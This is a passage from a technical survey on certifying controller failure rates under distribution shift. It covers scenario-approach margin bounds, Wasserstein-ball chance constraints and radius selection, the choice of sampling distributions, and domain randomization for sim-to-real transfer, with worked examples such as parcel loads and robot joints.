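A larger R makes μ/R smaller but brings more scenarios within reach of a failure. The payloads between 2 and 4 kg show the compromise. With 953 scenarios, a mismatch of one gram and β = 10⁻⁶ for each margin, typical counts give these bounds:

| Margin R | Scenarios that count | ε̄(s_R) | μ/R | Bound on V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 10 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
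| 45 g | 22 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| 100 g | 49 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.113 |

The worst shift described above would produce a failure rate of about 0.033, so the best of these bounds overstates it by a factor of about 2.5. When all the payloads lie within one gram of each other, even a 20 g margin puts every scenario within reach of a failure, so the method correctly gives no guarantee.

The designer may try several margins and keep the best bound. Trying h of them raises the probability of a false bound to at most hβ, here 3 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing β by h to offset this increases ε̄ only slightly, because ε̄ depends on β only through the logarithm of 1/β.

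The margins worth trying can be roughly estimated in advance. If the probability within R of the boundary is about ρR, the sum ρR + μ/R is smallest at R = √(μ/ρ), where it equals 2√(ρμ). For the payloads, ρ is 0.5 per kilogram, so the best margin is about 45 g. Because this minimum loss is proportional to √μ, reducing the mismatch a hundredfold reduces the loss only tenfold.

The designer can also build the margin into the design instead of checking an existing design against it. If the rated load has to cover every sampled payload plus 45 g, only the heaviest payload counts, and the bound drops from 0.084 to 0.044, but the robot must be rated for 45 g more. The theorem covers both approaches because the perturbations used in the design need not match the margin used in the check.

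Campi and colleagues tried both on data from NASA flight experiments with a scale-model aircraft. They fitted a band that predicts lift from two flight angles, using 1,350 points from 12 flights in which the aircraft stalled and recovered. They chose perturbations as large as the typical differences between flights. For an ordinary band, the complexity rose from 16 without perturbations to 108 with them, and the risk bound rose from 0.032 to 0.120. A band fitted to perturbed points was 18 percent wider, but its adversarial complexity was only 14 and its bound 0.029. On four flights outside the design data, the added margin reduced the misses from 1.92 percent of the points to 0.34 percent. These figures don't directly test the bounds, which count a point as a failure if any perturbation of it falls outside the band.

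Counting the scenarios that have a failure anywhere within R can be harder than designing the controller. With linear bands and common distances, checking each scenario means solving a small convex program. In general, it requires a non-convex search, for which Campi and colleagues suggest checking a grid of points. If the grid misses a failure, the count and the bound are too low.

### Deployment distributions chosen after the design

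The bound holds even if an opponent chooses P′ after seeing x* and moves probability to the places where x* fails, provided P′ stays within μ of P. The inequality V′(x) ≤ V_R(x) + μ/R is true for every x and every such P′ at once, and its right-hand side does not involve P′. A correct bound on V_R(x*) from the sample therefore gives a bound on V′(x*) that holds for every such P′. The total variation and density-ratio transfers have the same property.

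Campi and colleagues used this freedom to test how loose the bound is. They drew 500 points uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and took their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. A failure is a new point outside the hull. With μ = 0.001, they tried 30 margins between 0.001 and 0.059 and obtained the best bound, 0.2088, at R = 0.023, with an overall confidence of 99.9 percent. Near the edge of the disk ρ is about 2, so the rough rule gives almost the same margin, 0.022. The mismatch term μ/R contributes 0.043 to the bound. The remaining 0.165 corresponds to an adversarial complexity of about 44, so most of the bound comes from points near the edge of the hull and from the limited sample.

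They then computed the actual risk under two unfavourable distributions. In the first, they moved all the probability in an outer ring of the disk to the disk's edge, making the ring as wide as μ allowed, about 0.03. The risk was 0.0719. Much of this movement added no risk, because parts of the ring already lay outside the hull. In the second, they looked at the finished hull and moved only the probability just inside its boundary to just outside it, which raised the risk to 0.1178.

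With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound fell to 0.0662 at R = 0.0061, and the actual risks were 0.0259 and 0.0374. In both experiments the bound was about 1.8 times the risk under the shift designed against the hull. Worse shifts may exist, so the gap between the bound and the worst-case risk may be smaller. The example is also favourable, because it has only two dimensions and the points near the boundary are easy to see. It is therefore little guide to how tight the bound would be when each scenario is a whole trajectory.

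### From Prohorov balls to Wasserstein bounds

Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006), in *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, enforced each constraint throughout a neighbourhood of its sample. They drew the samples from a central distribution, and their ambiguity set contained every distribution within a given Prohorov distance of it. Two distributions are within Prohorov distance q if some coupling keeps paired draws within q of each other except with probability at most q. The argument above then gives V′ ≤ V_q + q without Markov's inequality.

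Setting R = √μ in Markov's inequality shows that a Wasserstein distance of μ implies a Prohorov distance of at most √μ, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 guarantees only that the Prohorov distance is at most about 0.032. But the Prohorov distance uses one number both for how far scenarios move and for how often they move further, so its value depends on whether we weigh payloads in grams or kilograms. The Wasserstein version uses separate numbers for these and lets the designer tune R. Heinlein and colleagues add that the Prohorov distance is hard to evaluate even for common distributions.

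Tseng, Bitar and Tang (2016), in *Random convex approximations of ambiguous chance constrained programs*, returned to the problem of replacing an ambiguous program with a randomly sampled convex one. Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, addressed drifting environments by using the Wasserstein distance and giving each sample a neighbourhood of its own size. An earlier Wasserstein result with the same assumption on μ as the theorem of Campi and colleagues applied only to designs that satisfy the constraint throughout every neighbourhood, while their theorem also covers an ordinary scenario solution. Unlike the earlier bound, theirs depends on the observed complexity, so it is lower when the data are favourable.

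Two applications to dynamic systems followed. In November 2025, Georgios Pantazis and four colleagues applied the theorem to parked electric vehicles whose batteries serve as shared storage, in *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*. The car park's manager has to schedule energy purchases over 12 time steps without knowing when cars will leave or how much storage they will provide. The researchers set μ = 0.001 and an overall β of 10⁻⁵, tried 30 margins between 0.003 and 0.25, and designed schedules from 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scenarios. They tested these schedules on 40 shifted distributions within the ambiguity set, with 10,000 test scenarios each. The average violation rate of the schedules with a margin stayed below the certified level. Schedules designed without a margin had a much higher rate, which exceeded the level certified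 for the robust schedule with 2,000 scenarios. This is a mild test because the guarantee covers each distribution separately, and an average over 40 distributions could hide a high violation rate on one of them.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, used recorded trajectories to estimate which states a system can reach at each time step. A new trajectory fails if it leaves the estimated sets at any step. They ran five experiments on a system with two state variables, using 1,000 trajectories each, and tested the sets on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different distribution. In that distribution, the starting state and the disturbance had slightly shifted means and standard deviations about 5 percent larger. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was at most 0.0243. The observed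 failure rate stayed below its bound for all three set shapes they tried: balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (a class of symmetric polytopes).

Even for this small shift, though, R has to be as large as 0.486, measured over the whole trajectory, to bring μ/R down to 0.05, and that is before we count any scenarios. Pantazis and Chong caution that the extra term can grow considerably for larger shifts unless the designer retunes R.

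### Where the mismatch comes from

An obvious objection is that μ has to come from outside the sample, since neither μ nor the total variation distance can be determined from the sample. Campi and colleagues assume a known upper bound, and reply that a designer with data only from P needs some such information to control the risk under P′.

Suggestions for choosing μ are rather general. The energy-storage researchers propose calibrating it from historical variability and validation data. Heinlein and colleagues call the size of an ambiguity set difficult to estimate and mention bootstrapping, which resamples the data to see how much an estimated distribution varies. Both methods measure past variation, so they cannot account for a kind of change that is absent from the records. If the validation data come from deployment itself, the designer may not need μ. Testing the finished controller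 on 270 independent deployment scenarios without a failure certifies V′ ≤ 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁶, whatever the distance between P and P′.

The theorem is therefore most useful before deployment, when engineers can derive μ from physical knowledge such as the accuracy of a sensor. Knowing the largest possible error helps them much more than knowing the average. If obstacle positions in the simulator are never wrong by more than 2 cm, every pair in the coupling lies within 2 cm, so a margin of 2 cm gives V′ ≤ V_R with no extra term. If engineers know only that the error averages 2 cm, the margin must exceed 40 cm for the extra term μ/R to fall below 0.05.

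## Wasserstein ambiguity sets built from data and the choice of radius

The margin method measures the mismatch from the sampling distribution P, which nobody has observed directly. Another approach starts from the data. The empirical distribution P̂_N gives probability 1/N to each of the N recorded scenarios, and the designer requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution Q within Wasserstein distance r of it:

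$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le r} Q\{\delta : f(x,\delta) > 0\} \le \varepsilon.$$

If this ball contains the deployment distribution P′, then V′(x) is at most ε. The difficulty is choosing r.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, developed the approach for expected costs. They compare the ball to the set of distributions that a statistical test with threshold r would not reject given the data. A Wasserstein ball can contain both discrete and continuous distributions. Some other distances are unsuitable when P is continuous. Such a P gives probability zero to every recorded value, so its total variation distance from P̂_N is 1, the maximum. Balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence also exclude P, because every distribution in them gives positive probability to each recorded scenario.

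### The sum of the smallest distances

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann found an exact test for whether a decision meets this requirement, which they give in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. For a fixed decision x, let D₁ ≤ D₂ ≤ … ≤ D_N be the distances from the recorded scenarios to the nearest unsafe one, with zero for any scenario that already fails. The decision qualifies if and only if

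$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} D_i \ge r.$$

If εN is not a whole number, the last distance counts in proportion.

Every distribution in the ball can be reached by moving probability away from the recorded scenarios, with the probability moved times the distance totaling at most r. Moving one scenario into the unsafe set adds its distance from that set, divided by N, to this total. The smallest total that raises the failure probability to ε comes from moving the nearest scenarios first, and it equals the left-hand side. If the left-hand side is at least r, no distribution in the ball fails more often than ε.

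Suppose a robot's rated load has to cover parcels of varying weight, and the five heaviest of 100 recorded parcels weigh 9.9, 9.8, 9.7, 9.6 and 9.5 kg. With a rated load of 10.1 kg, these parcels are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 kg below the limit. The distances add up to 2.0 kg, and dividing by 100 gives 0.02 kg, so the worst-case failure probability stays within ε = 0.05 for any radius up to 0.02 kg. If the next two parcels weigh 9.4 and 9.3 kg and the radius is 0.03 kg, the opponent can also move the sixth parcel and three-eighths of the seventh parcel's probability to the limit, which raises the worst-case failure probability to about 0.064.

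The test works only for positive r. At r = 0 every decision passes it, however many recorded scenarios fail.

Dividing both sides by ε makes the requirement more intuitive. The nearest 5 percent of scenarios must lie on average at least r/ε from failure, which is 0.4 kg in the example. Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently derived the requirement in this form. Each gram of radius adds 20 grams to the required average distance when ε is 0.05 and a kilogram when ε is 0.001.

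Unlike a scenario program, this approach allows some recorded scenarios to fail. For example, a rated load of 9.8 kg qualifies for a radius of 0.006 kg even though one recorded parcel is heavier. The test also applies to any fixed decision, including a trained neural-network controller, and requires only a proven lower bound on each distance if the exact value is unavailable.

### Finding the best decision

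Checking one decision is easy once the distances are known, but searching for the best one is harder. Consider a linear constraint, under which a scenario is unsafe when a(x)ᵀδ ≥ b(x). The distance is then

$$D_i = \frac{\max\{b(x)-a(x)^\top\delta_i,\,0\}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert_*},$$

where the denominator is the dual norm, which measures how strongly the constraint reacts to a unit change in the scenario. The maximum in the numerator makes the problem non-convex, because the optimizer has to choose which recorded scenarios to give up. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann handle this with one yes-or-no variable per scenario.

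For the running example, with 953 scenarios and 10 parameters, the reformulated program has 953 binary variables, 964 continuous ones and 1,907 constraints. An ordinary chance constraint on the same data also needs 953 binary variables, so the ball adds only continuous variables and constraints. A scenario program needs no binary variables. The reformulation also covers several linear safety conditions at once, but only if the uncertainty does not multiply the decision variables.

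Exact programs of this kind become too slow for large problems. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, studied three faster substitutes. One of the most common, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) approximation, replaces each distance with a signed distance, so a scenario that fails badly counts as a large negative number. In the parcel example no recorded parcel fails, and the approximation gives the exact answer, 10.1 kg. But suppose the heaviest record is 100 kg instead of 9.9 kg, perhaps through a typing error. The exact method lets that record fail and raises the rated load to 10.15 kg. The approximation has to offset the record's negative distance with the other four distances, which requires a rated load of 28.1 kg.

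The other two substitutes are the Bonferroni approximation, which divides ε among the separate safety conditions, and ALSO-X, which limits the expected size of a violation. Chen and colleagues prove that each of the three can be arbitrarily far from the best decision and that none is always better than the others. All three are conservative, so they sacrifice performance without weakening the guarantee.

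### Sampling error and shift

The radius has two separate jobs, which the triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance makes explicit:

$$W(\hat P_N, P') \le W(\hat P_N, P) + W(P, P').$$

The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the mismatch between sampling and deployment, which no amount of data from P reduces. To be sure that the ambiguity set contains P′, we need a radius at least as large as the sum of bounds on the two terms.

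A radius calibrated only for sampling error therefore does not account for a shift. Suppose parcel weights are spread evenly between 0 and 10 kg. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks towards zero and the rated load approaches 9.5 kg, which 5 percent of parcels exceed. If every parcel in use is 1 kg heavier, 15 percent exceed it. Collecting more data can even leave the robot less protected, because the larger radius needed for a small sample may have happened to cover part of the shift.

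Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees require the radius to vanish as the sample grows, so they address overfitting but not shifts of appreciable size. They prove a bound on the extra expected loss in deployment with a separate term for the shift, proportional to the distance between P′ and the ball of radius r around P. This term is zero once the ball contains P′. Another term grows with r, because a more cautious decision adds to the loss. The bound can therefore be smallest at a positive radius even with unlimited data.

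Engineers who know the size of the shift but not its direction can use this result by setting r to that size. Li and colleagues find that robust satisficing can do better when engineers know the direction but have badly underestimated the size. That method fixes an acceptable expected loss and limits how fast the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the data. Their theory covers only losses that change gradually with the scenario, so it does not apply to a violation probability.

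### Concentration bounds and dimension

The standard way to cover sampling error is a concentration bound, which limits the probability that P̂_N lies far from P. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved the one that most later work uses. If each scenario consists of m > 2 numbers and P has sufficiently light tails, then for r ≤ 1

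$$P^N\{W(\hat P_N,P)\ge r\} \le C e^{-cNr^m}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives

$$r = \left(\frac{\ln(C/\beta)}{cN}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Raising the confidence level increases the radius r only slightly. In dimension 10, tightening β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² roughly doubles the logarithm and increases r by about 7 percent. Reducing r requires much more data, because r shrinks only as N^(−1/m). Halving it takes 2^m times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in dimension 10.

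A better proof could not remove this obstacle for distributions in general. Suppose P is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube, and divide the cube into N smaller cubes of equal size. Many of them will contain no recorded scenario, and the probability inside those must move roughly the width of a small cube to reach a recorded scenario. Each small cube is half as wide as the whole cube with 953 scenarios, and still a quarter as wide with a million.

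The constants C and c depend on the dimension and on the tails of P, and Fournier and Guillin do not give numerical values for them. To compute a numerical radius, a designer has to find usable constants elsewhere and also needs information about P that the scenario theorem does not require.

The dimension that determines how quickly the radius shrinks with more data may be smaller than the number of recorded coordinates. *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (Dedecker, Fischer and Michel, 2026) instead uses the covering dimension of the support, which reflects how many small balls are needed to cover all possible scenarios. If a road profile has 50 recorded heights but three underlying quantities determine them smoothly, the covering dimension can be 3, and halving the radius then takes eight times as much data.

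### Smaller radii and what they guarantee

A guarantee for a decision can be valid even if the ball does not contain P, as long as the decision's worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least its expected loss under P. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the smallest sufficient radius often shrinks much faster than N^(−1/m).

Blanchet and colleagues use a weaker requirement in their profile inference method. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes the method as choosing the smallest radius at which the ball probably contains at least one distribution that shares an optimal decision with P. That radius shrinks as N^(−1/2) in any fixed dimension, so halving it takes only four times as much data. But the result holds only in the limit of large samples, and it gives a confidence region for the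 optimal decision without bounding how often a particular controller fails after 953 scenarios.

Gao proves a finite-sample bound that holds for all decisions at once. With a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the true expected loss is at most the worst-case loss over the ball plus a remainder of order 1/N. The main conditions are that the loss or its gradient changes gradually with the scenario, that P satisfies a concentration condition, and that the family of decisions is not too rich.

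A violation probability fails the first condition because it is the average of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. The designer can bound this loss from above with a ramp that equals 1 for a failing scenario and falls to 0 at distance R from failure. The ramp has slope 1/R, so its average can rise by at most r/R within the ball, much like the term μ/R in the margin method. For the rated load of 10.1 kg with r = 0.02 and R = 0.6, the ramp averages 0.017 over the recorded parcels and r/R is 0.033, which add up to the same 0.05 as the exact test gives. The designer would still have to verify the other conditions of Gao's theorem before applying it to the ramp.

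Designers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, use the rest to design a controller for each of several radii, and pick the radius whose controller performs best on the held-out data. Xie recommends this because the constraint is overcautious when it ignores the physical limits on scenarios. Cross-validation may well produce a good controller, but it does not show that the ball contains P. A small validation set without failures is only weak evidence of a low failure rate, and because the validation data also come from P, they cannot reveal a shift away from it.

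It is also hard to judge whether the chosen radius is reasonable. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, repeat the complaint that a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world terms.

### Computing the radius from the data

A concentration bound must hold for the least favourable P, even when the data show that the actual P is much easier to learn. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, instead compute a bound from the observed sample. They divide a bounded region containing all possible scenarios into M cells and move each recorded scenario to a representative point in its cell. They use the number of scenarios in each cell to calculate a confidence interval for the cell's true probability, chosen so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability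 at least 1 − β. They then use an optimization program to find the cell probabilities within these intervals that give the largest transport cost, assuming that probability within a cell travels as far as the cell allows.

The size of the program depends on M but not on N, and solving it usually takes a few seconds when M is below 200. On MiniBooNE, a dataset of more than 100,000 records with 50 numbers each, Figueiredo and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.5 with 100 representative points. The existing method, which uses the full empirical distribution, gave a bound above 11 at the same confidence. Both bounds are on the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square displacement. They also hold for the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which is the average displacement and so is never larger.

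The ball is now centred on the representative points, so the sum-of-distances test has to weight each point by its share of the sample. The radius is still large for a chance constraint. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the 5 percent of the probability nearest to failure must lie on average at least 10 units from it. The method requires independent samples and a known bounded region. Like every concentration bound, it accounts only for sampling error.

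### An unsafe radius in Portland

Data from the deployment environment can help in choosing a radius that covers the shift, but only if the selection rule measures the right thing. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, report a case in which it did not. They used 247 observations from other watersheds to predict how tree cover affects dissolved oxygen in Fanno Creek, a stream in Portland. This is a causal prediction problem rather than a chance constraint, but its radius must also cover a shift. Each prediction came with an interval guaranteed for every environment within the chosen radius of the source.

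They used 100 ordinary observations from the creek to choose among several radii. For each radius, they fitted a map from the source data to the target, then selected the positive radius for which the mapped data most resembled the creek data. Each increase in the radius made the map change the data more and worsened the resemblance, so the rule selected the smallest positive candidate, 0.2.

The actual shift was 1.165. At the selected radius, the narrower of the two types of interval missed the reference value for all four levels of tree cover. It covered all four values at 2.0, the first radius tested that exceeded the shift. The other type covered them at 0.2, but only because it was about 14 times as wide.

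The same rule had worked in a simulated example, so Felekis and colleagues call it a useful heuristic that can mislead. It favored a close fit, but the guarantee required a ball large enough to contain the target. In Portland, the variable that shifted was observed in the creek, so comparing its distribution there with its distribution in the source would have been a better guide.

### The parcel problem as a scenario program

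A scenario program sets the rated load to the heaviest recorded parcel, 9.9 kg. It has one decision variable, so the probability that V exceeds 0.05 is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. This design also passes the sum-of-distances test for a radius of 0.01 kg.

To get the same confidence from a ball, we need a radius that covers the sampling error. If weights are known to lie between 0 and 10 kg, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound for one-dimensional data, gives about 1.7 kg. The designs then compare as follows:

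| Design | Rated load | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario program | 9.9 kg | V ≤ 0.05, with β = 0.006 |
| Ball, r = 0.02 kg | 10.1 kg | failure rate ≤ 0.05 for distributions within 0.02 kg of the data |
| Ball, r = 1.7 kg | about 44 kg | V ≤ 0.05, with β = 0.006 |
| Ball, r = 1.8 kg | about 46 kg | V′ ≤ 0.05 for a mismatch up to 0.1 kg, with β = 0.006 |

The 44 kg design is absurd for parcels that never exceed 10 kg. It arises because the test doesn't include that limit. Moving 5 percent of the probability by 34 kg shifts the distribution by only 1.7 kg on average, so the ball contains distributions with 44 kg parcels. A designer who knew the limit would choose 10 kg. When there are many uncertain quantities, physical limits seldom determine the design so easily, but they can still remove impossible distributions from the ball. The radius of 0.02 kg gives a sensible design, but it is well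 below the typical sampling error of about 0.3 kg, so it doesn't certify V.

If the Wasserstein ball contains P, its bound holds for every decision at once, which the scenario theorem does not guarantee. The designer can therefore compare any number of controllers on the same data, and none of them has to come from a convex program or have low complexity. The sample size depends on the dimension of the scenario and not on the number of controller parameters, while the reverse is true for a convex scenario program. The ball may therefore be better suited to a large neural network that faces only an unknown mass and friction, while the scenario program suits a controller with 10 gains that faces a 50-dimensional disturbance.

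When a shift is the main concern, the margin method is often better, because its allowance for sampling error doesn't grow with the dimension of the scenario.

### Which changes count as small

The choice of distance between scenarios determines which shifts a ball of a given radius covers. Suppose a braking robot faces uncertain parcel weight and floor friction, and each of the 5 percent of recorded scenarios closest to failure would become unsafe with 0.5 kg more weight or 0.03 less friction. We measure distance as the change in kilograms plus w times the change in friction. With w = 1, the friction change is the shorter distance to failure, at 0.03, and the design qualifies for a radius of 5 percent of that, or 0.0015. With w = 100, the friction change has a distance of 3, so the weight change is shorter, at 0.5, and the radius can be 0.025.

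The second radius protects against a different shift from the first, although it looks safer. It covers a 25 g increase in every recorded parcel, while the first covers only 1.5 g, but it covers a friction drop of only 0.00025, while the first covers 0.0015. A weight of about 17, which makes the distance to failure the same for mass and friction, covers either the 25 g increase or the 0.0015 drop, but not both together. Engineers should choose such weights before they calibrate r, because a radius has no meaning without them.

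The usual norms can rank changes to a trajectory in ways that make little physical sense. If a 10 m/s gust that lasts one time step arrives one step late, the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes, gives a distance of 20 m/s. Raising the wind by 0.1 m/s in each of 100 steps gives a distance of only 10 m/s. In a ball based on this norm, the delay counts as the larger shift, even if the controller handles it easily. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm, which takes the largest absolute change, are popular partly because they keep the optimization linear.

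One can also change how the distance combines the movements of scenarios. The ordinary, type-1 distance averages them, so a few scenarios may move far. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts it with the type-∞ distance, which limits the largest movement. Under a type-∞ ball, the 10.1 kg design tolerates any radius below 0.7 kg, because only five recorded parcels are less than 0.7 kg from the limit. A type-∞ ball suits a sensor error with a known maximum.

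The type-∞ distance is less suitable for sampling error. If parcels come in two groups, one around 1 kg and one around 9 kg, the recorded shares of the two groups will almost never exactly match the true shares. Turning P̂_N into P then requires moving some probability across the gap between the groups, so the type-∞ distance between them is at least as large as the gap, however many parcels are recorded.

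## Choosing a distribution over unknown operating conditions

Some controllers go into service before anyone can record scenarios from deployment. A team that builds the first digging robot for a new mine may know the range of soil stiffness from a survey but not how often each value occurs, so it has to choose the sampling distribution itself. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, argue that in many planning problems, specifying the deployment distribution is as hard as optimizing against it.

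The scenario theorem still applies, but a certified ε of 0.05 means that the controller fails with probability at most 5 percent under the distribution the team chose. This is a bound on the failure rate in use only if conditions occur with the frequencies the team assigned to them. If the unknown quantity never varies, as in the fleet with a shared payload, the 5 percent is a bound on the team's degree of belief that the controller will fail.

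Choosing a distribution means assuming a range for each quantity, a shape within that range, and how the quantities depend on each other. The dependence is easy to overlook. If a vehicle fails only when its brakes, tyres and dampers are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, independent uniform sampling produces that combination once in a thousand scenarios. If all three wear out together, it can occur once in ten. The shape also matters, even for an average. *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002) computes the gain of a mass on a spring, which is how far it moves in response to a slow force. The average gain was 2.31 with uniform distributions for the stiffness and damping, and 2.00 with narrow normal distributions centred on the same ranges.

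### Uniform in which variable?

Sampling a range uniformly favours some values over others, and the choice of variable determines which ones. Engineers who know only a range usually sample it this way, believing that it favours no value.

Suppose the damping coefficient c of a robot joint lies between 0.1 and 1, and the controller fails when c is below 0.14. If c is uniformly distributed, the failure probability is 0.04/0.90, or 4.4 percent. The same range can be described by 1/c, the speed that a unit force sustains, which lies between 1 and 10. The controller fails when 1/c exceeds 7.14, so if 1/c is uniformly distributed, the failure probability is 2.86/9, or 31.7 percent. The same controller therefore meets a 5 percent failure limit if c is uniform, but has about six times the allowed failure probability if 1/c is uniform.

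The discrepancy arises because a uniform distribution over 1/c gives c a density proportional to 1/c², which puts half the probability below c = 0.18. If c ranges from a to b and failures occur below s, the failure probability under uniform 1/c is always b/s times the probability under uniform c. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of c gives a failure probability of 14.6 percent. This answer is the same whether the model uses c or 1/c, but the logarithmic distribution is still a choice, and no more neutral than the other two.

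A wider range isn't necessarily more cautious either. If the first engineer raises the upper limit for c from 1 to 2, the failure probability drops from 4.4 to 2.1 percent, because all the added values are easy.

### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

*The uniform distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) justifies uniform sampling as the worst case under certain conditions, rather than by appeal to ignorance. It assumes that each manufactured part, such as a capacitor, deviates from its target value independently of the others, that deviations are equally likely in either direction, and that larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. The designer need not know which of the many distributions fitting this description is right. If the set of deviations that the system tolerates is convex and symmetric about the target, the uniform distribution over the full range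 gives the highest failure probability of them all.

The reason is easiest to see with one parameter. Any density in the class is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals from −t to t, where t is at most the full range r. If the system tolerates deviations up to g, its success probability on such an interval is g/t, or 1 if t is smaller than g. This probability is lowest at t = r, and a mixture's success probability is at least that of its worst component, so the uniform density on the full range is the worst case. With several parameters, the intervals become boxes. If the set of tolerated deviations is convex and symmetric, its largest cross-sections pass through the centre, so stretching a box adds only smaller cross-sections and lowers the success probability.

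The result can justify allowing deviations well beyond a worst-case limit. In an example by Lagoa and Barmish, a polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients is guaranteed to be stable only if no coefficient deviates by more than 0.021. They allowed deviations of up to 0.03 and estimated from a million uniform samples that the polynomial is stable with probability at least 0.9969 under every distribution in the class.

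Their theorem concerns a fixed design, but a designer can combine it with a scenario program. The designer samples the scenarios uniformly, solves the program, and checks whether the safe set of the resulting controller meets the condition. If it does, the certified ε holds for the whole class at the same β.

The argument does not hold when failures lie close to the target. Suppose a system fails for deviations between 10 and 20 percent of the maximum. Uniform sampling of the full range gives a failure probability of 0.1, while uniform sampling of the innermost fifth gives 0.5, and both distributions belong to the class. Lagoa and Barmish report a circuit with two uncertain capacitors that met its voltage limit with probability 0.69 under the uniform distribution but only 0.49 under the least favourable one. Searching only uniform distributions on smaller boxes is enough to find the least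 favourable distribution, but the search becomes intractable with many parameters.

The assumptions about the class also depend on the choice of variable. The joint's safe values, from 0.14 to 1, are not symmetric about the midpoint of 0.55, but a later version of the theorem covers them because it requires only that whenever a point is safe, the whole box between it and the target is safe too. So 4.4 percent is the highest failure probability for any density of c that is symmetric about 0.55 and never increases with distance from it. The same theorem applied to 1/c gives 31.7 percent. Both figures are correct for their own class, and the engineers still have to decide which class describes the joint. That question is reasonable for a capacitor made to a nominal value, but much harder to answer for soil stiffness, which has no target value.

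### Domain randomization

Roboticists often train controllers on samples from invented distributions. In domain randomization, they draw new simulator parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients or lighting, for each training episode. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the name in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, with random camera positions, lights and textures. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real webcam images, its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

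*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a theory of when policies trained on randomized simulators work on the real system. It treats the simulator as a set of possible systems that includes the real one, and assumes that training finds the policy with the best average reward over the set. Suppose some policy falls short of each system's optimal reward by at most C. Then the trained policy's average shortfall is at most C. Since a shortfall is never negative, the trained policy can fall short by at most C/w in a system that has probability w. With continuous parameters, w becomes the probability of drawing a system close to the real one, and the bound gains a small term for the remaining difference. Transfer can therefore fail if the training distribution rarely produces anything like the real system.

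Chen and colleagues also stress that the policy needs memory to infer from its observations which system it is controlling. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system follows x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No rule of the form u_t = kx_t stabilizes both cases, because no k lies within 1 of both −1.1 and 1.1. The rule u_t = −0.21x_{t−1}, which uses the previous state, stabilizes both.

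Theorems now also cover the choice of distribution for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) analyzes a designer who runs N experiments, estimates the system's parameters and randomizes uniformly over a confidence region around the estimate. The extra cost compared with the optimal controller then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and for large N no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The confidence region has to shrink as data accumulate because the bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the randomization, which would never disappear if the designer kept a fixed wide range.

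Fujinami and colleagues compared this with robust control, which designs the controller for the worst system in the confidence region. Robust control's bound is weaker for large N but can take effect after fewer experiments. In simulations, both methods stabilized a three-state system with less data than a controller designed for the estimate alone. They could not prove this advantage for domain randomization, because they could not rule out that a controller trained over a wide distribution does very badly near the true system and well elsewhere.

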